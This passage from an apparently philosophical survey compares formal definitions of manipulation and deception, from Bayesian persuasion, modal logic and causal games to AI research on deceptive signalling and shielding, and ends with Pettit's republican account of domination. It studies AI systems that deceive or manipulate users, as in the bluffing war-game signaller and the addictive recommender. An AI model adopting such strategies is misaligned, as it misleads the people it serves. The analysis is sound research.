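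The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows exactly what he has chosen and why. By law, he must report the result in full. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in his favour.)

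With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since the probability of guilt is only 0.3. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. To get more convictions, the prosecutor needs an investigation that sometimes points to guilt when the defendant is innocent, but not so often that the judge stops believing it.

Suppose it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of innocent ones. When it does, the probability of guilt is

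0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor sets q at 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to all of them and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

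He can't do better than 60%. Before the result comes in, the judge's expected later estimate of guilt must equal her present estimate, 0.3. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 0.5. If she convicts a fraction p of defendants, her average estimate is at least 0.5p, so p can't exceed 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A higher standard of proof would protect defendants more. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the limit would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

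The prosecutor's power depends on the requirement that he report honestly. If he could report whatever he liked, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an influencer who commits himself in this way gains at least as much as he could in any other communication game with the same target. The result gives an upper limit on what someone can achieve by controlling information alone. They think the assumption that influencers can commit themselves is often realistic. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and tobacco companies have commissioned outside studies whose precision they could limit in advance but whose results would have been difficult to suppress.

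### Did the prosecutor manipulate the judge?

People who use the model describe it in very different ways. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which applies it to traffic, praises its "inherent transparency". *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) likens the prosecutor's strategy to manipulation or concealment. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes him as pooling innocent defendants with guilty ones so that the judge wrongly convicts more people. "Concealment" isn't quite right for the original example, because the prosecutor deliberately limits what he finds out but reports all of it.

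Under most definitions that require damage to the target's reasoning, he would not count as a manipulator. He hides nothing from the judge, puts no pressure on her and exploits no weakness, and she makes no mistake with the evidence she has. He also does not lead her astray in Noggle's (1996) sense, because the investigation brings her beliefs closer to the truth on average. The average squared gap between her estimate of the probability of guilt and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent) falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

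The judge's verdicts, however, are no more accurate. Without an investigation she acquits everybody and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With it she is right about 30 of the 60 she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which is again 70. The prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. The judge counts these errors as equally bad, but most defendants would consider a wrongful conviction worse.

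Under two definitions that consider why the influencer chose his method, the prosecutor manipulates the judge. He does so under Klenk's because he chose the investigation to get convictions, not to show her what reasons there were. He does so under Gorin's even if he thinks she has sufficient reason to convict, because that isn't what motivates him. Under both definitions, a prosecutor who ran a perfect investigation would also manipulate the judge if he did it only because he expected to win more cases than by doing nothing.

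Whether the prosecutor meets Renzo's definition depends on the baseline. He hasn't interfered with the judge's efforts to respond to her reasons if the baseline is no investigation, but he has kept her from knowing which 30 of the 60 are innocent if it is the thorough investigation he could have run. The right baseline depends on what he owes her. A public prosecutor arguably owes a court his best efforts to find the truth. A soft-drink company that runs a public taste test, another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, doesn't owe shoppers a thorough comparison of every drink on the market.

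The judge's position also depends on who moves first. If she could credibly commit in advance to acquitting unless the investigation was conclusive, the prosecutor's best reply would be to investigate fully and accept a 30% conviction rate. She would then be right every time, but in the model she can't make that commitment. The prosecutor's advantage, like the flying-club chairman's, therefore comes from setting the terms on which someone else makes a rational decision.

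Neither model settles whether such steering is legitimate. Zhang and Parkes's calculation is the same whether parents want a child home safely or a firm wants her to spend her pocket money. Both models also assume that the target plans or updates perfectly, which on Noggle's Mistake Account excludes manipulation from the outset, so the absence of mistakes in them can't show that an influencer is innocent of manipulation. They do show that an influencer can keep a great deal of control over a perfectly rational target's choices, even if she is told exactly what he is doing.

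### The coach's timetable

The runner is also rational when the coach schedules every 1,500-metre session while she is at work. Suppose switching to the 1,500 would be worth 6 to her and staying with the 5,000 is worth 5. If attending the sessions means losing pay worth 3, switching is worth only 3, so she stays. She gets 5, which is 1 less than if the coach had done nothing and she had switched. A bonus worth 2 for staying would also have kept her in the 5,000, but she would have got 7, which is 1 more than if he had done nothing. An observer who saw only which race she trained for couldn't tell which method the coach had used.

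On Mills's usage, the coach hasn't manipulated her, because he changed only the external features of her choice. On Barnhill's, he has manipulated her situation, since staying with the 5,000 is now her best response. The sessions have to be at some hour, but he picked this one because she would be at work, and he would move them if she changed her shifts. If a club secretary had picked the same hour because the track was free, the 1,500 would have been just as impractical for her, but the secretary would not have manipulated anyone and would presumably be willing to look for another slot.

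If the coach tells her that no other time was available, he deceives her as well as restricting her options. If he admits why he chose the hour, she can object to his reasons, but she still can't train for the 1,500 without losing pay until somebody changes the timetable.

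## Logical and causal definitions of manipulation

The mathematics of incentives and evidence shows how far an influencer can steer a rational target, but it doesn't define manipulation. Logicians and computer scientists have written several definitions, partly to check whether an artificial agent manipulates people. A formula has to include every condition its author relies on, so it is often easier to find counterexamples to a formula than to a definition in words.

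### Deliberate influence that the target doesn't know about

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, propose that an influencer manipulates a target when he deliberately uses her as a means to some result while making sure that she doesn't know it. They express this in modal logic, which adds operators such as "she knows that" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". For an influencer i, a target j and any statement φ, their operators are:

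- Kⱼφ: j knows that φ.
- Bⱼφ: j believes that φ.
- Eᵢφ: i's actions lead to φ, whether or not he means them to.
- Eᵈᵢφ: i deliberately brings it about that φ.

The last two differ over side effects. Suppose a man crashes his car on purpose to collect the insurance, and the crash kills somebody. His actions lead to the death, but he deliberately brings about only the crash. Leturc and Bonnet also require that people know what they are deliberately bringing about. This excludes Joan, Kate Manne's example of a woman who gives extravagant gifts to make her relatives feel guilty but has never admitted this to herself.

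Writing ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", their simplest formula for manipulation is

Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ).

In words, i deliberately brings it about that the target does φ and that she doesn't know he deliberately got her to do it. The coach who hides the rival's results fits this formula if φ is "the runner starts slowly".

The full formula also allows i to bring about something else by the same act. Leturc and Bonnet need this clause because, in their logic, a person who deliberately brings about a whole need not deliberately bring about each part. Their example is someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake but doesn't deliberately eat the dough and the hazelnuts independently.

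The formula has eight versions, because the influencer can make the target act or stop her from acting, her conduct can be deliberate or not, and he can keep her from knowing that he is influencing her or from even believing it. The last distinction matters if the runner suspects her coach but can't be sure, because he has then kept her from knowing what he is doing but not from believing it.

Leturc and Bonnet define three related kinds of influence in the same language:

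- Coercion is Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ). The influencer gets the target to do something deliberately and makes sure she knows that he is getting her to do it, like a robber who points a gun.
- Persuasion is EᵈᵢBⱼφ. He deliberately gets her to believe something.
- Deception is persuasion that hides something connected with the new belief. In a "credible lie", for example, he believes that φ is false, gets her to believe it, and makes sure she doesn't know that he thinks it false: Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼBᵢ¬φ).

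### A seller and a customer

Their worked example is an online seller who tells a customer that she can trust him, that she won't find a better product and that she is free to check for herself. (Psychologists have found that the words "you are free to" can make people more likely to comply.) There are four possible worlds:

- In *w*, the seller builds trust to get her to buy, and she buys.
- In *v*, she trusts him and buys, but he wasn't trying to get her to buy.
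- In *u*, she buys without trusting him, and knows that he meant her to buy.
- In *a*, she neither trusts him nor buys.

In this logic, a person knows something if it is true in every world she can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the actual world is *w*. The customer can't tell *w* from *v*, and in *v* the seller isn't deliberately getting her to buy, so she doesn't know that he is. In the model, he also deliberately brings about her ignorance in *w*. Both parts of the formula are therefore true, so he manipulates her. In *v* she makes the same purchase with the same knowledge, but nobody has manipulated her.

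Leturc and Bonnet conclude that the seller coerces the customer in *u*, although the description of *u* includes no threat and no removal of an alternative. They describe coercion as influence "by means of pressure", but their formula has no term for pressure, so it covers any successful influence that the influencer makes sure is open. Under this formula, a coach who shows the runner her true split times and tells her that he wants a slower start would be coercing her. Scheduling the 1,500-metre sessions during her working hours would count as manipulation if he hid his reason and as coercion if he explained it.

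The manipulation formula is also too broad in one respect. Friends who lure someone to a restaurant for a surprise party manipulate her under this definition, because they deliberately get her to go and make sure she doesn't know why. That result is acceptable only if "manipulation" isn't a criticism. The formula is too narrow in other respects, since it excludes guilt trips and nagging that the target sees through.

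Leturc and Bonnet prove that their logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive exactly the formulas that hold in every model of the kind they describe. They also prove that if i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, then i's own actions lead to φ, and they take this to show that a manipulator bears some responsibility for what his target does. But the theorem's conclusion uses the operator Eᵢ, which also covers side effects, so the link it establishes between the manipulator and his target's act is no closer than the link between the man who crashed his car and the death.

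They also point out that a modeller can rule out manipulation only relative to a finite list of statements she assumes the agents can reason about. An agent who thinks of something outside the list might still be manipulating someone. Their longer article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), uses the same definition.

A more practical problem is that the modeller has to specify what each agent deliberately brings about in each world. The logic then determines whether this amounts to manipulation, but it doesn't show what a real seller or program is deliberately doing. Researchers who use causal models have tried to infer this from how the agent would behave if circumstances were different.

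### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are concerned with systems that come to manipulate people although no designer intended it. Instead of a single definition, they propose four properties that a definition could use:

- *Incentive*: changing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
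- *Intent*: the system influences people as part of a systematic pattern that serves some objective, and not by chance.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves her worse off.

They find difficulties with all four. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation, because an untrained network with random settings could, by a very unlikely chance, behave manipulatively. It isn't sufficient either, because a system may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded. A definition without intent would cover a system that did something covert and harmful only once, while trying out actions at random. But there is no agreed way to measure intent.

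Covertness is hard to measure too. A person may not know how a system makes its decisions, how its designers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. By that reasoning, the father who openly makes Janice feel guilty about her trip to Brazil coerces her, though she could still have gone.

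To measure harm, researchers need a baseline. If they use the person's state before the influence, a reader whose news feed keeps her well informed counts as changed, and so perhaps as harmed. They could instead compare her with how she would have developed without the recommendation system. But without it, she might have seen posts in random order, in order of date or as recommended by a competitor, or she might have used no platform at all.

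*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) combines several of these properties. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. This definition is easier to apply to conversations than a formula, but the phrase "subverts autonomy" leaves most of the philosophical disagreement unresolved.

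### A path through the runner

Of the four properties, incentive has the most developed mathematics. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can affect its own utility by way of some variable X. For the coach who may hide the rival's results, the causal influence diagram contains this path:

publish or hide → what the runner knows → her opening pace → the coach's utility

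Suppose the coach's utility is 1 if the runner starts slowly and 0 otherwise. The coach knows that the rival is out of form. The coach's best decision is to hide the results, which earns him 1. To check for an incentive to control her pace, we imagine that he still hides the results but that she runs at the pace she would have chosen if he had published them. She would lead from the start, and he would get 0. Because the two utilities differ, he has an instrumental control incentive on her pace.

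The general condition is that, for every policy that is optimal for the agent,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here E[U] is the utility the agent expects, and E[U(X_d)] is the utility it would expect if X took the value that some decision d would have given it while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If the rival is in good form, the runner sits in the pack whether or not she sees the results. The two expected utilities are then equal, so the coach has no such incentive in that race.

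Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, an engineer can rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers. If there is a path, some choice of numbers would create an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as reliable as the modeller's knowledge of what causes what.

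The criterion excludes side effects. Suppose a teammate also relies on the noticeboard and runs a bad race because the results are missing. If her race makes no difference to the coach's utility, no path to his utility runs through it, so he has no incentive to mislead her, although he does mislead her by following his best policy.

The causal definition works less well for beneficial influence. A coach who shows a runner her true split times also wants to change her pace by changing what she believes, so the causal path is the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn. It has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive, so treating every such path as manipulation would rule out teaching.

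Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for her actual clicks. This removes the path to reward through changes in her opinions, but keeps the path through offering posts that she was likely to want. It works only if the model accurately predicts what she would click with her original preferences, excluding the effects of earlier posts.

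### What the influencer intends

An incentive concerns what an agent could gain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same diagrams to define what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent as the one it took.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would want to start the fire just as much if something else were going to destroy it.

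The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. The definition uses a set because people can have several reasons for acting. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look generous and to save tax, and no one of these would be enough by itself. She intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it can be left out of the set. The formula also allows the agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

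When the rival is out of form, the coach gets 1 by hiding the results and 0 by publishing them. He intends the runner's slow start, because publishing would also get him 1 if she were guaranteed to start slowly. He also intends her ignorance, because publishing would get him 1 if she stayed ignorant even after he published the results. He doesn't intend his teammate's bad race, because guaranteeing it wouldn't make publishing any better for him.

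An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about what causes what. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

This definition of intention gives sensible answers, but it needs additional conditions to define manipulation, as another of Ward and colleagues' examples shows. A recommendation system earns 1 if a user watches what it recommends and 0 if not. She is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the system can tell which. She watches anything that matches her preference or is addictive, so the system can earn 1 every time by showing her what she wants or by showing her addictive videos. Ward and colleagues call the second policy manipulative, but the system intends her to watch under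 both.

A modeller could distinguish the policies by imagining a user whom addictive videos don't tempt. The helpful policy would still earn 1 from her, and the addictive one would earn 0. This comparison works only because the modeller has already decided that wanting comedy is a good reason to watch a video and that being hooked is not.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs or goals. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a user who feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get him emergency help.

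The same test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The added sentence guaranteed that outcome, but it also revealed what the instructions were for, which more likely explains the refusal. An observer using the test on a person or a machine has to change one fact without revealing others.

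### Deception in a war game

By 2023, Ward and three of the same co-authors had already defined deception in causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition in terms of a signaller S and a target T. S deceives T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. S does not believe φ.

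In this sense, T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

In their main example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its own type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target leaves it alone, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

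In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy, on which it retreats when weak, would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 every time, so the signaller intends the target not to attack. The target acts as though it had seen that the signaller is strong, which is false, and the signaller knows that it is weak.

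Even without a signal, however, the target would think the signaller was 90% likely to be strong and would hold back, so the signaller doesn't create the false belief. Its signal counts as deception by comparison with the honest policy, under which a weak signaller would have revealed its weakness. Formal definitions of deception therefore need a baseline, as definitions of threats do.

The definition of belief is also questionable. The runner who can't see the results thinks her rival is equally likely to be in or out of form. She stays in the pack, as she would if she had seen that the rival was in form, and she would lead if she had seen that the rival was not. By this definition, she believes that the rival is in form, though if asked she would say she had no idea. The coach then counts as deceiving her about the rival's form. That may be the right verdict, but it depends on a false belief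 that she doesn't hold.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead represents a listener's beliefs as probabilities. She revises them according to how likely she thinks the speaker would be to say what he said in each possible state of the world. In the simplest model, she assumes that what he says is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and the coach says that the rival is in form, her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If he says nothing and she reads nothing into his silence, it stays at 0.5. This model can distinguish lying from hiding results, but it assumes a trusting listener, so it wouldn't suit a runner who has learned to doubt her coach.

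### Preventing deception without preventing teaching

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first removes the path from the signaller's decision to the target's during training, so the signaller learns as if it couldn't influence the target. This works in the war game. The signaller cares only about the action that suits its type and learns to retreat when weak.

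In their second game, the target has to guess a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller is usually rewarded for a correct guess, but one time in ten a particular wrong guess would earn it more. Without the path, the signaller cannot affect its reward, so it has no incentive to mislead the target or to inform it, and it learns nothing.

The second method, called *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only after checking that the new policy doesn't deceive the target in any possible situation. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But the games were tiny, the target's policy never changed, and checking every situation might be impossible in a more realistic problem. Shielding also prevents only what the definition counts as deception, so it would allow a signaller to nag the target into a decision without giving it any false beliefs.

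### Benefit in place of intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define deception without requiring intent, because intent is difficult to attribute to existing systems. They adapt their definition from research on animal signals. A signaller deceives a receiver if the receiver registers something from the signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if X were true, but X is false. The signaller can deceive by withholding a signal as well as by sending one. A white lie that helps the receiver is still deceptive if it also benefits the signaller.

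Their definition of manipulation has a similar form. A language agent's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and the response results from at least one of the following:

1. the agent has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
2. the human has adopted a faulty mental state; or
3. the human is under pressure, because the agent imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

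A benefit to the agent could be a higher reward or a lower loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Since designers choose these quantities, they can often check whether a response benefited the system. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to distinguish manipulation from error, but an error can also benefit the agent. If the coach posts last year's results by mistake and the runner starts slowly because of them, her response benefits him and rests on a false belief. He therefore meets the definition, even though he did not know he was misleading her.

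The three causes come from the philosophical accounts of bypassing, trickery and pressure, so the definition covers most of their combined cases but also shares their vague terms. Kenton and colleagues admit that it may be too broad. It could apply to frightening pictures of diseased lungs, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, or a joke that works by briefly making the listener believe something false. They would rather detect too much than too little, which is reasonable for flagging possible manipulation but less so for accusing someone of it.

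Variations of the coach example can show how the definitions handle side effects, beneficial influence and influence in plain sight. In the first row of the table, the teammate's race does not affect the coach's utility. In the other rows, the coach wants the runner to start slowly and makes sure she knows it.

| What the coach does | Concealed deliberate influence | Control incentive | Deception in a causal game | Benefit-based manipulation |
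|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the results, which also misleads a teammate | No | No | No | No |
| Shows the runner her true split times | No, but it counts as coercion | Yes | No | No |
| Nags the runner until she gives in | No, but it counts as coercion | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the benefit-based definition separates the nagging from the split times as most people would. It does this by including pressure as a cause, but it doesn't specify how large a penalty the agent has to impose. A coach who says he'll be a little disappointed by a fast start is also imposing a penalty.

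### Influence that gets past the target's senses

A different approach starts from where the target ends and the rest of the world begins. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

- Vₜ, the inner state of a living system, which Critch calls its "viscera";
- Aₜ, its active boundary, which the inside mainly controls and which we can interpret as its actions;
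- Pₜ, its passive boundary, which the outside mainly controls and which we can interpret as its perceptions; and
- Eₜ, the environment, meaning everything else.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment would affect the inside only through perception, and the inside would affect the environment only through action. Real boundaries leak. Critch measures the inward leak, or *infiltration*, as

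I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

combined over time, for example by averaging. This is the information, in bits, that the environment gives about the system's next inner state and action, beyond what its present inner state, action and perceptions already give. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards, as when someone reads a person's thoughts without her having expressed them.

Suppose the coach, like the neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case, has had a device implanted in the runner's brain. Before the race he tosses a fair coin where she can't see it. The device makes her start fast if it lands heads and slowly if it lands tails. To an observer who knows everything about her mind and senses, but not how the coin landed, the two starts are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the observer learns how the coin landed, no uncertainty remains, so infiltration is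 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the device worked only half the time, and otherwise she chose a pace at random, her pace would match the coin three times in four and infiltration would be about 0.19 bits.

Now suppose there is no device. The coach tosses the coin. If it lands heads, he tells her that the rival is out of form, and if it lands tails, he tells her that the rival is in form, whatever the truth. She believes him and starts fast or slowly accordingly. His words are already part of her perceptions when she acts, so an observer who knows what she heard can predict her pace exactly and learns nothing more about it from how the coin landed. Infiltration is 0 − 0 = 0 bits, as it would be if the coach had told the truth.

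The measure therefore detects only influence that the target has no chance to filter. Lies, nagging and guilt trips arrive through the senses, so they score zero. The imaginary subliminal advertisement is the standard example of bypassing someone's reason, but it also scores zero if light reaching the eyes counts as perception. One could restrict perception to what a person consciously considers, but one would then have to decide what counts as bypassing deliberation, which is the problem the philosophers started with.

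The right place for the boundary isn't obvious even for physical objects. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) proposes inferring statistically where a person ends and her tools begin, partly because technologies that shift this boundary can be associated with a loss of agency. Suppose the runner paces herself by a watch, and the coach tosses his coin to decide whether to make it run fast or slow. If the watch is part of the environment, she reads a false time through her eyes and infiltration is zero. If it is part of her inner state, he has set part of that state directly and infiltration is 1 bit.

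Infiltration isn't always objectionable, either. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. This crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it, as long as Bailey "decides" to open up and Alex doesn't break Bailey's decision-making process. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on the unconscious runner's knee changes the runner's inner state without going through her perceptions, but the runner has agreed to it.

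The measure can also miss the kind of influence it seems best suited to detect. If the coach always set the device to make her start slowly, infiltration would be zero, because an observer could predict her pace without learning more about the environment. To detect the device, the modeller would have to consider what would happen if the coach set it differently. Infiltration would also be zero if he had the device implanted but never switched it on, even though he could still take over her next race.

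## Domination as uncontrolled power to interfere

The runner would have good reason to want the device out of her brain even if the coach never switched it on. Republican philosophers would say that he dominates her. "Republican" refers here to ancient Rome, not a modern party. In Rome, the opposite of a free person was a slave. The republican account of domination is now standard, and many rival accounts began as objections to it.

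### Pettit's three clauses

Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, an article that later appeared in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. he has the capacity to interfere;
2. he can do so with impunity and at will; and
3. he can do so in certain choices that she is in a position to make.

Interference, in the first clause, is a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choice worse. An influencer can reduce her options, change what she expects to get from them, or change what she actually gets. Pettit counted manipulation as interference from the start, whether by controlling an agenda, shaping beliefs and desires by deceptive or non-rational means, or secretly rigging the consequences of what people do. He later simplified the forms of interference to removing, replacing and misrepresenting options. *Domination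 and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) adds credible threats to do any of these.

Deception counts as interference because someone misled about an option, like someone threatened with a penalty, no longer has the choice they would otherwise have had. The power to deceive people can therefore be a source of domination even if nobody uses it.

As with threats, one needs a baseline to say that a choice has become worse. A pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, although he has only failed to act. So does a pharmacist who will sell it only at an extortionate price. But interference need not be wrong. In Pettit's example, someone who deliberately occupies the only telephone box to stop you making a call interferes with you, even if he has every right to be there.

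For Pettit, the capacity to interfere must be ready for use, so an influencer who would still have to develop it does not yet dominate anyone. In the 2026 paper, Pettit also requires the influencer to know that he has the material power to interfere, since he can't use a power he doesn't know about.

An influencer has impunity, in the sense of the second clause, if his target can't retaliate, no authority will punish him, and he need not justify himself to anyone. He can interfere "at will" if he doesn't have to wait for some independent condition to be met, such as a conviction. Few people have unlimited power of this kind, but many have a good deal of it. Pettit's examples include a husband who can beat his wife and expect only mild disapproval from the neighbours, and a jailer who hardly bothers to hide what he does to prisoners. A judge whose sentences follow the law and are open to appeal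 can do far more to a person than most husbands can, but she interferes without dominating because she lacks impunity and cannot act at will.

The third clause allows domination to be local. An employer may dominate a worker in the workplace and nowhere else. Domination therefore varies in extent as well as intensity, and some areas of life matter more than others. Pettit now says domination is beyond doubt objectionable when it affects "basic liberties", the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating and moving house.

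None of the clauses mentions consent, so a worker who freely signed a contract letting her employer treat her as he likes is still under his power. Republicans have long rejected contracts of slavery for this reason.

Pettit thinks both parties will usually know about the domination, because money, muscle and official rank are easy to see. He makes an exception for the power to manipulate people behind the scenes, because those subject to it may not know that anyone has it.

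### The kindly master

The main argument for this definition concerns slaves whose master leaves them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets it against Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free so far as nobody interferes with their choices. On Berlin's view, these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. They are certainly better off, but their master may start whipping them tomorrow if he feels like it, and it seems odd to look for political freedom among slaves at all. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

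Berlin had used a similar argument against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants to do. Pettit points out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin avoided this by requiring that every option be open, including those the person doesn't want, so the argument from adaptation refutes Hobbes's view but not Berlin's.

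Republicans answer Berlin with a parallel argument about ingratiation. Berlin's view implies that a slave becomes freer as he learns to stay on his master's good side and the master interferes less. But if a prisoner can't free himself by changing his own wishes, it is hard to see how a slave could free himself by using flattery to change his master's. Pettit quotes Mary Wollstonecraft's complaint that wives who depended wholly on their husbands became cunning, mean and selfish. They became skilled at managing their husbands because they were dependent, and the skill didn't end their dependence.

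A master's good character may still affect how much he dominates. In 1996 Pettit held that a benign master who merely happens to have harmless inclinations dominates as much as any other. But one who accepts a code of honour and lets people rebuke him for breaking it dominates a little less, because he can't interfere with complete impunity. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held that only external checks reduce domination, except for inner obstacles as disabling as a deep neurosis. The earlier view seems more plausible if other people can hold the master to his code, but that is close to an external check.

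### Freedom whatever the powerful may want

Republicans express the lesson of the kindly master by saying that freedom has to be *robust*. A person must be safe from interference whatever she herself wants to do, and whatever the powerful party wants her to do. One can write this as a condition on possible wills. Let O be the set of options in her choice and W the set of wills that the powerful party might have. Let I(x, w) mean that he would interfere with option x if he had will w. Her preferred option is x\*, and his actual will is w\*. Leaving aside differences over what counts as a hindrance, the three views require the following:

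- Hobbes: I(x\*, w\*) is false.
- Berlin: I(x, w\*) is false for every x in O.
- Republicans: I(x, w) is false for every x in O and every w in W, except where the interference is under suitable control.

Suppose the runner could race over 1,500 metres, race over 5,000 metres or rest, and her coach might be friendly, bored, jealous or angry. To judge whether she is free, Hobbes would check only whether the coach, in their actual mood, interferes with the option she chooses. Berlin would check all three options in that mood, and a republican would check all three in each of the four moods, which makes twelve combinations.

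The condition needs a limit, because a man who doesn't mind going to prison can assault almost anyone. If W, the set of possible wills, included wills like his and any interference counted, no law could make anybody free. Pettit therefore asks whether the influencer could interfere with "little or no difficulty or danger". The modeller varies what the influencer wants but holds fixed his abilities and the penalties he would face. Working out how badly off the target would be under the worst of the influencer's possible wills requires a way of measuring power.

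In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) accept robustness but reject the exception for controlled interference. They think republicans make freedom depend on a moral judgement about which constraints are acceptable. On their view, freedom is the robust absence of all relevant constraints.

| Conception | Options that have to be open | Wills of the powerful that matter | Do suitably controlled constraints reduce freedom? |
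|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frustration (Hobbes) | The preferred one | The actual one | Yes |
| Non-interference (Berlin) | All | The actual one | Yes |
| Independence (List and Valentini) | All | All | Yes |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | All | All | No |

Pettit's example of a locked cupboard shows how his view differs from freedom as independence. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads for it tonight, he refuses. On Pettit's view, Bob is carrying out her own instructions and doesn't dominate her. If freedom is independence, his refusal makes her less free, though she may have been wise to arrange it. The two views also differ over a just law against theft. List and Valentini can say, as people often do, that the law justifiably takes some freedom away, while a republican has to say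 that it takes away no freedom of the kind that matters most.

Pettit rejects the charge of moralising because, he says, "arbitrary" power is unchecked power, which an observer can identify without deciding whether anyone is using it well. The strength of this answer depends on his account of what a check is.

### Three readings of "arbitrary"

A slave who has learned his master's moods can predict him quite well and is no freer for it, so arbitrary power isn't the same as unpredictable power. Republican theorists have proposed three other readings of "arbitrary".

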